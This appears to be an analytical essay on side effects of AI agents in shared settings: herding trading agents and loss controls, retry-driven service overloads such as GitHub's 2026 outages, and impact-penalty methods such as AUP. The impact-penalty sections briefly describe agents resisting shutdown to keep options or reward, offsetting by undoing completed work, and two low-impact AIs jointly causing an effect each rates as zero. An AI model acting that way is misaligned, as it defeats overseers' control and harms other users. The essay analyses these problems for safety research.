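| | Large outside sale | Smaller outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Agents without controls | 17.3% | 6.7% |
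| Agents with an exchange-style trading pause | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Agents with an automatic freeze on their orders | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Agents with hard loss limits | 9.2% | 3.3% |

The freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after the price falls unusually sharply within one minute. The loss limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding, and also cap how many shares it can own. Either control removes the agents' effect on the large sale.

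The exchange-style pause copies the current US system, which stops trading for five minutes if a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. That band follows the average price of the previous five minutes, so it moves down during a steady decline. The smaller sale never produced a fall sharp enough for the pause to help.

Loss limits work only if they stop an agent from trading. Wang and Saxena replaced them with stop-loss orders that sold the agent's holding at the same 3% threshold. Such orders protect a single investor, but they became the main danger when every agent used them. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds.

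Even in an hour without any shock, the freeze halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. To test whether it also traps investors in a share whose true value has fallen, Wang and Saxena ran a version in which that value dropped by 8%. Agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their users lost more than users who kept their shares. With both controls, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

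In the simulation, value traders never pause, panic or run out of money, so halting the agents removes sellers and leaves the buyers in place. In the 2010 Flash Crash, however, many of the programs that paused belonged to firms that would otherwise have been buying, and share prices collapsed without them. The five-second halt stopped buyers and sellers together and gave both time to return. If AI agents come to do much of the buying as well, halting only the agents could deepen a fall, a danger the simulation leaves out.

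### Regulators in 2026

Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could set off a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about AI trading agents at registered brokerages, including questions on "correlated trading decisions" and herding. By September, the brokerage Robinhood was reporting more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents.

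Some older rules restrain trading directly. After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. It also requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The European Union requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders. By contrast, among the AI trading systems that Wang and Saxena reviewed, none of the seven with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model.

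Limits on single orders would not have prevented the simulated crash. An order to sell 300 shares passes any reasonable check, even when 400 agents send one within the same few minutes. If all the agents trade through one broker, it can spot the combined selling and freeze them together, but if they are spread over 20 brokers, each broker sees only about 20 small sales.

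## Overload of shared online services

When a shared website or database is slow to answer, agents can make it slower by sending their requests again. The added delay can then lead to more repeated requests. A similar spiral occurs when trading agents sell into a falling market and push the price down further.

### How a queue spreads delay

Requests reach a server at irregular intervals, so some have to wait even if the server can keep up on average. In the simplest model of a queue, both the gaps between requests and the work each one needs are random. A server that can handle μ requests a second and receives λ then takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds to respond, on average. Each extra request also delays the others by a total of λ/(μ − λ)² seconds, the queue's equivalent of the delay that a road toll charges for. For a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second:

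| Requests per second | Average response time | Total delay one more request causes the others |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| 900 | 10 milliseconds | 90 milliseconds |
| 990 | 100 milliseconds | 9.9 seconds |

An agent using a half-idle server delays the other agents by a total of about as much time as it spends waiting itself, but when the server is close to capacity, that total delay rises to 99 times the agent's own wait.

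Waits can be long even when average demand is low. If 10,000 agents all check a server at nine o'clock and it handles 1,000 requests a second, the last agent waits ten seconds. Most programs give up after a set time, called a timeout. With a five-second timeout, half of these agents get no answer, and if they all retry after the same delay, they arrive together again. If the requests were spread evenly over a minute, about 167 would arrive each second and hardly any agent would wait.

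### Retries and lasting overload

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 900 new ones, and agents retry each failed request up to three times. If more than 1,000 attempts a second arrive, the service becomes overloaded and answers only 600 a second in time, because it wastes the rest of its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

Let f be the share of attempts that fail. If attempts fail independently, a new request fails for good with probability f⁴, since all four attempts have to fail. In a steady overload, the number of requests that eventually succeed must equal the number the service can answer:

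900(1 − f⁴) = 600.

This gives f⁴ = 1/3 and f ≈ 0.76. About 24% of attempts succeed, so agents make 600/0.24 = 2,500 attempts a second. Of every 900 requests, 300 fail permanently.

Suppose the overload began with a 30-second burst of 1,500 new requests a second. When the burst ends, demand returns to 900, which the service could handle before, but retries keep attempts at 2,500 a second, so the service stays overloaded. It recovers without help only if demand falls to about 616 new requests a second, at which point attempts drop to 1,000. Without retries, only 900 attempts a second would arrive after the burst, and the service would recover once it had cleared its queue.

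No agent can fix the overload alone. While it lasts, an agent that tries once succeeds 24% of the time, and one that tries four times succeeds 67% of the time. If all the agents stopped retrying, every request would succeed. On an ordinary day, no requests fail and no agent retries, so testing an agent then would not reveal any harm from its retry policy.

Engineers call this a metastable failure, a term from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). Brooker (2021) quotes that paper's argument that the feedback loop is the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failure. Such failures are rare. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, reports that mechanisms such as caches and load balancing prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in public clouds. Real services also lose capacity more gradually than the one in the example, and some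 users give up, which helps the services recover.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

The early internet had a problem of this kind. Computers send data in packets and resend any packet that isn't acknowledged. In 1984 the engineer John Nagle warned that if delays grew longer than the time senders waited before resending, the network would fill with copies of packets it was already carrying, and stay full. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

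Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, reported that figure and proposed a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Packets were rarely damaged in transit, so a lost packet almost always meant that part of the network was full. Under Jacobson's rules, a sender that loses a packet starts again with a single packet, builds up quickly to half its previous rate, and then speeds up slowly until the next loss. If the same packet is lost repeatedly, the sender waits longer before each retry.

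These rules also tend to even out the senders' shares. If one sender has 12 packets in transit and another has 4, a loss that affects both cuts them to 6 and 2, which halves the gap. Both then add packets at the same pace, so the gap stays at 4 until the next shared loss halves it again.

Nobody forced computer owners to adopt the rules, and a sender that ignored them could have taken a larger share of the network. The rules probably spread anyway for several reasons. They were part of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that many connected computers used, so most people got them without choosing them, and cheating would have meant rewriting the system's networking code. Slowing down also did little harm, because a file that arrived a bit later was usually just as useful. Senders also benefited directly because they stopped sending needless copies of their own packets.

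Jacobson recognised that senders' restraint could prevent overload but could not guarantee fair shares, because only the machines where traffic meets have enough information to enforce them. The rules for senders apply to each connection separately, so a web browser with six connections to a site can get about six times the share of a browser with one. The 1999 web standard recommended that browsers open no more than two connections per site, but by about 2008 the major browsers were opening six.

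AI agents still send packets using rules descended from Van Jacobson's TCP congestion control. These rules don't limit how many requests an agent makes or how often it repeats them, which depends on the developer's software and increasingly on the model. Since a few companies make the most popular agents, defaults that avoid overloading servers could spread through their products, as Jacobson's rules did through Berkeley Unix. Servers can also return an error that specifies how long to wait, which is a clearer signal than a lost packet.

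In other ways, agents have less reason to hold back. A user can override an agent's default restraint by telling it to keep trying until it gets a restaurant table. If only one table is left, an agent that waits may lose it, whereas a program fetching a file in 1988 could wait a second and still get it. Voluntary restraint therefore seems realistic for ordinary look-ups, but not when agents are competing for something scarce.

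### GitHub's outages in 2026

GitHub has published accounts of its outages in 2026. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) named the rapid spread of coding agents since late December 2025 as the main driver of its growth. It had begun a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025, but by February had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. In its May availability report, GitHub (2026) again attributed the growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic work.

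Growth then accelerated. GitHub's chief technology officer wrote in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (Fedorov, 2026) that monthly commits, or saved sets of changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by late October, developers had pushed code to GitHub 17.9 billion times in 2026, more than in the previous two years combined.

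The outage on 17 August lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. The following account comes from GitHub's status statement, reproduced in Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026), and GitHub's report for August (2026).

1. Traffic at one data centre reached a new peak. A helper program that handles network traffic for one of the services hit its limit on simultaneous requests.
2. GitHub's software should have started more copies of the helper. But the scaling rule tracked the load on the main service and ignored the helper, so it added none.
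3. Requests backed up until four load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, reached their own limits. This slowed the login checks that many other services depend on.
4. GitHub's own gateways retried failed requests and overloaded the load balancers further. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, and about half of some kinds of download.
5. Slow replies triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copies of the editor repeatedly asked for the access tokens they need to use Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. Requests to the token service rose from between 7,000 and 9,000 a second to between 70,000 and 100,000.

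Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the token service took until 21:02. Engineers can't fix an editor on users' computers during an outage, as Hochstein (2026) points out in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, so they had to act on the server. They blocked the token requests and then gradually let them back in. In the worked example, the same step would cut arriving attempts to below 1,000 a second until the service recovered.

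Each copy of the editor requested a token only for its own user. The overload was a joint side effect of these requests, and it would have been just as bad without any single copy. The overload did not require AI agents, since an editor can retry without any agent running. On 12 August 2025, months before the surge in agent use, retry queues overwhelmed load balancers and degraded GitHub's search for almost four hours, according to GitHub (2025).

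Other outages in 2026 had various causes. The explanations below come from the reports already mentioned and from *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues*, which GitHub published in March.

| Date | Cause, according to GitHub | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Security policies blocked access to storage that GitHub's own machines needed | Configuration |
| 9 February | New versions of two popular apps sent more than ten times as many read requests, just after GitHub had shortened the life of a cache from 12 hours to 2 | Load and GitHub's own change |
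| 5 March | A switch to backup equipment left a data store unable to accept changes | Configuration |
| 23 April | A bug in the merge queue affected 2,092 pull requests, in some cases undoing earlier changes | Software fault |
| 27 April | A search system became overloaded, probably because of a botnet | Probable attack |
| 26 May | An automated review suspended an account that GitHub's own build system needed | GitHub's automation |
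| 6 August | A routine update briefly reduced capacity in services that were already close to their limits | Capacity |
| 26 August | A burst of events overwhelmed a shared database during a daily peak | Capacity |

AI agents do not appear in any of these explanations. GitHub links agents to the growth in traffic, and links that growth to some of the outages, but it has not published how much of the load agents caused on any of these days.

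The press has made the link more directly. While the August outage was still going on, Bishop (2026) described GitHub's capacity planning as "outrun by AI coding tools" in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*. After Fedorov's statement, Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* observed that the rise in commits matched the growth in AI-written code. That inference is reasonable because GitHub had already attributed much of its growth to agents.

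Fedorov also wrote that no code or configuration change had caused the outages on 6 and 17 August. This is consistent with the faulty scaling rule, which was already in place and did no harm until traffic grew. The failure on 17 August required both the growth and the rule, much as the smoke in Coase's case required both the wall and the fires.

Agent traffic is probably not the only cause of GitHub's August failures. In the spring, Gergely found in *The Pulse* that GitHub's load had grown about 3.5 times over two years, while other developer services, such as Vercel and Linear, had kept up with record growth. By July 2025, Google was reportedly preparing for a tenfold increase in code, months before GitHub started its own preparations. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has published equivalent load figures for those companies, and GitHub was moving to new data centres at the same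 time. Still, it suggests that better planning would have prevented some of the harm. With less agent traffic, GitHub would probably have avoided the August failures at least for a while, but ordinary growth could have exposed the same weak points later.

Fedorov wrote on 20 August that GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores since promising better reliability earlier in the year. Even so, *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents in October, compared with five in August, though these counts do not measure severity.

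### Automated traffic on public sites

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, can buy more servers, but free sites run by charities and small teams have fewer options. These sites have publicly complained mostly about crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Crawlers draw on the same server capacity as personal agents, though they don't carry out tasks for individual users.

In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources. This is because people tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those close to readers, while crawlers also fetch obscure pages that have to come from its central data centres. A limit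 based only on the number of pages requested would therefore not fully account for the load from crawlers.

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in May, costing the site more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. After the site blocked AI crawlers, traffic to its downloadable files fell by 75%.

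In March 2025, Drew DeVault, the founder of the small code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote that fighting crawlers was taking between 20% and 100% of his working time each week. The crawlers used tens of thousands of internet addresses, and each address made no more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured, so limiting requests per address could not have stopped them.

These reports come from the affected operators, who know the traffic directly but also have a reason to stress the worst cases. Scraping also hampers larger companies. GitHub's status statement lists scraping attacks on its download servers among the factors that slowed its recovery on 17 August.

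### Defences when one user runs many agents

| Defence | Main benefit | Effect when one user runs many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per client | Contains a single faulty program | Fails if each agent can get its own account or address |
| Growing, random delay before each retry | Spreads out requests that failed together | Weak, because some agents keep sending while others wait |
| Queue | Absorbs short bursts | First come, first served favours whoever sends most |
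| Charge per request | Makes users pay for the load they add | Works, since the bill grows with the total |

Limits meant to protect users can also cause errors for them. On 9 February, a surge in requests to Copilot's coding agent exceeded an internal limit, and 154,000 users saw errors until GitHub raised the limit, according to *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026). A separate limit for each customer keeps one customer's surge from affecting the rest, but the operator must know which agents belong to which customer.

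Delays work only if the client detects that it should wait. On 5 May, a GitHub system that creates virtual machines hit a storage limit, but the error had an unexpected code, so the system did not slow down. About 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine in the affected region failed.

Delaying retries also does not necessarily relieve a lasting overload. If 900 new requests keep arriving every second and agents make up to four attempts at each, waiting longer between attempts changes when the retries arrive but not how many arrive per second. Waiting helps if an agent sends nothing else in the meantime. Suppose the 900 requests come from 9,000 agents that each send one every ten seconds. If every agent waits 15 seconds between attempts, whether new requests or retries, only 600 arrive per second and the service recovers. But if each user grows impatient and starts a second agent,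 1,200 arrive per second and the overload continues.

Queues need a maximum length. If clients give up after five seconds and the server handles 1,000 requests a second, a first-come, first-served queue that stays longer than 5,000 requests makes every answer arrive too late. Taking requests from each user in turn would stop one user's agents from crowding out the rest, but only if the server can tell whose agents they are.

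An operator can also reject some requests before doing any work on them. *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the engineer Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who argues that the real fault in August was that GitHub collapsed under excess demand instead of degrading gracefully. He recommends rejecting the least important traffic first and having clients slow down after a rejection, without retrying. This can work well inside one company, but less well on the open internet, where any agent can label its request important.

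GitHub is introducing retry budgets, which cap the total number of retries between its services. In the worked example, capping retries at 10% of new requests would limit attempts to 990 a second, so the overload could not last. GitHub can impose a budget on its own services but not on other companies' agents, so it has to reject their retries when they arrive.

**Prices**, like the charge on a shared stock, work even if the operator can't tell whose agents are whose. To discourage retries, the operator has to charge for failed attempts too, which customers may resent when the service is at fault. A fixed price also can't respond to a sudden overload, so the operator would still need a way to reject requests. ITWriting's *GitHub reliability and scalability* blames GitHub's troubles partly on "too much for free". Constantin reports that GitHub's Enterprise customers can now pay for the AI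 credits they use. However, another company's agent can open pull requests without using any Copilot credits.

Free allowances bring back the problem of extra accounts. A public site like Wikipedia can't charge its readers without giving up its purpose. The Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access to companies, but a crawler can avoid paying by posing as thousands of ordinary readers.

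## Impact penalties designed for a single agent

A service can reject an agent's requests, but only a developer can make the agent less inclined to cause harmful side effects. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three general methods for doing so. Each one changes the agent's reward to penalize large effects on the world, so the designer doesn't have to list every object the agent should leave undisturbed, such as a vase or an electrical socket. All three methods score what a single agent could still do in its environment.

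### Three measures of impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the task reward r with

r − β · d(s; s′),

where d measures how far the current state s departs from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted (inaction), or the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction).

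Their measure is relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't get there. Then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Intuitively, an agent does damage when its actions prevent it from reaching states it could otherwise have reached. An older method measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking one vase was the same as for breaking a hundred.

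Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the reward the agent could earn on an extra goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

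Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is based on the intuition that an action with large side effects changes how well the agent could do at many unrelated goals. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses in this ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains options.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the agent a bonus for staying able to do other tasks later:

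β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)].

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, nᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and n′ᵢ is the number from the baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The intuition is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place.

### Work since 2020

The original tests used gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that AUP later worked with a single extra goal in SafeLife, a more complicated simulation. Even so, the 2023 review *Low impact agency* found many unsolved problems in just defining low impact.

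Recent work has kept the penalty but changed what it measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still compares each action with inaction, but penalises only losses and has the agent imagine other agents' situations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies AUP's formula to language-model agents, using overseers' scores to measure how far an action departs from a cautious default.

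*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do one another favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. *RLVP* (2026) penalised particular steps during training, such as repeating a request that a system had just refused. The agents still completed their tasks and almost never broke the rules. Both penalties require a designer to define harm, which the three older methods tried to avoid.

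### A drill that another robot needs

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a robot in a shared workshop with one drill. Ana's robot takes the drill from its hook to a bench five minutes away, finishes its job and stays there, holding the drill. Ben's robot needs the drill for half an hour to put up a shelf, so it waits by the hook. The table shows how long Ana's robot would take, starting an hour later, to bring about each of three outcomes if it tried. It could get the shelf finished by handing the drill to Ben's robot.

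| Outcome | Ana's robot still has the drill | It returned the drill at once | It never took the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill at the bench | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Drill on its hook | 5 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Ben's shelf finished | 35 minutes | Already done | Already done |

In this example, an outcome that is n minutes away scores 0.99ⁿ. For each outcome, the future-task method takes the lower of the robot's score and the score of a robot that never took the drill, then averages the results. Keeping the drill gives (0.951 + 0.951 + 0.703)/3 = 0.87, while returning it gives (0.951 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.98. The robot therefore has a reason to return the drill if β is large enough to make the walk worthwhile.

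Relative reachability and AUP do worse with the stepwise baseline, which both papers favour. A robot that stands still holding the drill is doing nothing, so its penalty is zero however long Ben's robot waits. But returning the drill incurs a penalty of 0.016 under relative reachability, because the drill is now five minutes from the bench. Under AUP the penalty is 0.13 before scaling, because AUP also counts the changes that bring the other two outcomes closer, including the one that helps Ben.

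Krakovna and colleagues also got good results with a version of relative reachability that compares the agent with one that never acted and ignores how long it takes to reach a state. That version gives a penalty of zero here too, since Ana's robot could still hand over the drill.

Both stepwise methods can look ahead by simulating what would happen if the robot did nothing after its latest action. They would then penalize Ana's robot when it took the drill, because in the simulation the robot never returns it. But the penalty is the same whether or not the robot later returns the drill. The future-tasks paper by Krakovna and colleagues illustrates this flaw with an agent that opens the front door on its way to a shop. Wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door, but the agent was already penalized for the broken vase when it opened the door, so it has no reason to go back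 and shut it.

In a simulation by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, two agents share a key. The first agent loses 1 point by returning it, which saves the second agent 90 points.

### Whose options the penalties protect

All three methods score what the acting agent could do. Another agent can lose options while the acting agent keeps its own, so such a penalty can miss the loss.

Although Ben's shelf contributed most of the difference in the future-task result, the score depends on how soon Ana's robot could get the shelf finished. If her robot could put it up by itself in ten minutes, the measured loss from the shelf would fall by about two thirds, even though Ben's robot would have waited just as long. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticised the methods on this ground in 2021, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still describes the protected futures as "the agent's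 own options".

Turner and colleagues reasonably reply that different goals tend to depend on the same things. As few as five randomly generated goals stopped their agent from shoving a crate into a corner, though nobody had told it to avoid this. By the same reasoning, an agent that protects its own options will often protect other agents' options too.

This is convincing when a robot breaks something, because a broken drill is no use to either robot. It fails when one robot has something the other needs, because Ana's robot has more options when it holds the drill, while Ben's robot has fewer. Most harms from congestion and depletion are of this second kind.

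In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the other party's options directly. They generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They estimated the bystander's empowerment, meaning how much its choice of actions affects the state of the world three steps later. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. The 96% figure came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

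The random baseline makes some of these losses hard to interpret. In one layout the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. An assistant acting at random sometimes moves the box by accident, so the bystander does worse with the trained assistant than with the random one, but no worse than it would with an assistant that does nothing.

### When the others adapt

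To use an inaction baseline, a developer has to predict what the other agents would have done. The prediction usually comes from a model or from past experience, in which those agents follow their old habits. If they change their habits in response to the new agent, the prediction is wrong.

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for such responses, since it starts from the current state at every step. That keeps the prediction up to date, but it also treats anything the others have done to protect themselves as normal. Suppose Ben gets tired of waiting and rents a second drill for $20 a day. His shelf now goes up on time whether Ana's robot hogs the first drill or does nothing, so the comparison shows no harm from the hogging, even though Ben is still paying for the rental.

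A baseline in which Ana's robot had never acted would count the rent, but it requires knowing how Ben would have behaved over several weeks in a workshop without that robot. A developer can find this out only in a simulation, by running the weeks again without the robot, much as Yan and colleagues reran their simulated market with one company's model replaced.

Researchers also disagree about how to handle chance. The future-tasks paper describes a person who comes into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

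By contrast, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances. They worry that in a chaotic environment, almost any action changes the course of events, so a penalty based on one particular course would punish almost everything the agent does. A high penalty would stop the agent from acting, while a low one could let it cause real harm. A market of agents that react to one another seems likely to have this problem. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on their suggestion.

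### Obstructing other people's changes

A penalty can also give an agent a reason to stop others from doing what they are entitled to do. Other people's actions can close off options too, and if the penalty counts every lost option regardless of who caused the loss, the agent may be penalized less for preventing an action than for allowing it.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent has an unrelated errand. With either relative reachability or AUP's measure, an agent whose penalty used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because once the customer had eaten it, the agent could no longer reach any state that contained it. In a shared codebase, an agent with this kind of penalty might restore an obsolete file each time a colleague's agent deleted it.

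Comparing the agent with inaction fixes this, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. In the future-tasks paper, agents interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with one. The paper also proves that in a deterministic environment, no policy can earn a larger bonus than following the baseline policy, because the agent's score on a task is γ^max(n, n′), which can't exceed the γ^n′ it would get by following the baseline. This problem is the closest to being solved of those discussed here, although the proof doesn't cover random environments and computing the baseline still requires predicting how other agents adapt.

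The inaction baseline can also lead to a problem called offsetting. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would have fallen and broken, may collect its reward and then put the vase back to avoid a penalty for changing what would have happened without it. Offsetting could do more damage in a shared environment, where a coding agent might merge a fix, collect its reward and then revert the fix after other teams had started to rely on it.

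Krakovna and colleagues propose preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent still earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo work, but also the incentive to return the drill.

### Small penalties and a large joint loss

Suppose 960 agents share a 1,000-gigabyte disk. They all finish work at midnight, and each has 1 gigabyte of temporary files on the disk. An agent would lose 0.01 points for the time it takes to delete its files. The penalty for leaving them is λ times the share of the disk they fill. With λ = 1, that is 0.001 points, so each agent leaves its files on the disk.

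In the morning the disk has 40 gigabytes free. A hundred users each have a job worth 10 points that needs 50 gigabytes for a few minutes, and none of the jobs can run. The users lose 1,000 points, while the penalties add up to 0.96. Ten agents could have prevented this by deleting their files, losing 0.1 points in total.

The penalty would still fail if it also protected the ability to run a 50-gigabyte job. If any one agent had deleted its files, only 41 gigabytes would have been free and the jobs still couldn't have run, so each agent's own effect on that ability is zero. The penalty would have worked better if the agents had finished one at a time, because the agent that reduced the free space from 50 to 49 gigabytes would have received a large penalty. The failure occurs when agents act at about the same time or don't know what the others have done.

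Raising λ above 10 makes every agent delete its temporary files, but it can also stop agents from doing useful work. With λ = 12, an agent whose useful result fills 100 gigabytes loses 1.2 points, so it won't do a job worth 1 point. Turner and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in their gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option. With λ above 1, their agents never reached the goal. Lindner and colleagues add that the range of useful values may be so narrow that a designer who lowers λ in steps skips it, going straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

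Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes a way to exploit this gap. Two AIs, each required to have a low impact, calculate how to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each evaluates its impact only as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and nothing would change. With both switched on, the laser deflects the asteroid. The designers want this joint effect, but agents could produce an unwanted one in the same way.

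### Is doing nothing safe?

The stepwise methods assign no penalty to inaction. That suits a cleaning robot, which breaks nothing while idle, but not a car on a motorway, which, as Lindner and colleagues point out, will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that on a winding road, where doing nothing always ends in a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee all over the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

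Stopping is safer than letting go of the wheel, but a stopped vehicle still blocks the road. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who spent 50 minutes behind two driverless Waymo taxis that didn't move at a green light, and who finally called the police. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo taxis ran out of charge in San Francisco and blocked traffic, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. The cars had been idling in gridlock and then held up traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Waiting in the jam drained their batteries, and the dead cars must have made the jam worse.

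Four days later, the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews (Reuters, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*, 2026). Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into active emergency scenes.

Maxwell (2026) notes in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Their readiness to stop may be part of the reason. But stopping protects the people in front of the car to the detriment of those behind it, and a penalty that treats stopping as harmless leaves out the people behind.

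Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say that it should be a safe policy. The future-tasks paper says that it only has to represent what happens by default, because the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes that would have occurred without it. These are two different jobs, and a driverless taxi needs a separate baseline for each:

- To measure its effects, the comparison should be with a road that the taxi never entered. Blocking an ambulance then counts as something the taxi did.
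- As a fallback when it doesn't know what to do, the taxi should pull out of the traffic and then stop.

Before going idle, a workshop robot should hang up the drill and a coding agent should release its locks. Someone has to work out these fallbacks for each environment, so impact penalties lose some of the generality that made them attractive.

### What carries over to many agents

Any definition of a side effect on another agent also needs a baseline. In a shared environment, the useful baseline is usually what would happen if the agent were absent, rather than if it skipped its latest action, because an agent that skips an action can still be in the way.

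Measuring lost options instead of changed objects also works when agents share an environment, provided that the options belong to the other agents. By that measure, Ana's agent did serious harm when it used up the day's calls to the hotel database, because Ben's agent could no longer look up prices. Yang and colleagues show that such losses can be measured in a small gridworld without knowing what the bystander wants.

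Their measure counts how much control someone has but not whether that control is useful. Krakovna and colleagues had already raised this problem, noting that empowerment could stay the same if an agent destroyed one option and created another. If Ben's agent could look up 300 hotels in Porto instead of 300 in Prague, it would have as many options as before, but Ben would still have no prices for Prague.

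## Rewarding an agent for how others fare

Ana's agent could weigh Ben's losses against its own gains if it had an estimate of how much his options are worth to him. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and published it at a conference in 2022. Their method adds other agents' expected future reward to the agent's own reward, rather than subtracting a penalty for impact.

### The formulas

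In the basic version, one agent finishes its task before anyone else starts. It doesn't know who will come next or what they will want, so it works from a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s′) is the total reward that a later agent can expect if it starts from state s′. Two entries on the list may stand for two agents, or for two guesses about the same agent. Every step of the task earns α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is the agent's original reward. The last step also earns

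γ · α₂ · F(s′),

where F(s′) measures how well the final state suits the others. There are three versions of F:

- average: Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)
- worst case: the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- no credit for help: Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to the others. If α₁ is 1 and discounting is negligible, the agent will sacrifice up to α₂ of its own points to gain the others one point.

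Suppose Ana's robot has finished with the workshop drill and can leave it in one of three places. Ben's, Cara's and Dev's robots are equally likely to need it next, and each loses a point for every minute it walks to get it. The table gives the walks in minutes. The last column uses the original walk wherever the new one is shorter.

| Where the drill ends up | Ben's | Cara's | Dev's | Average | Longest | Average, no credit for help |
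|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
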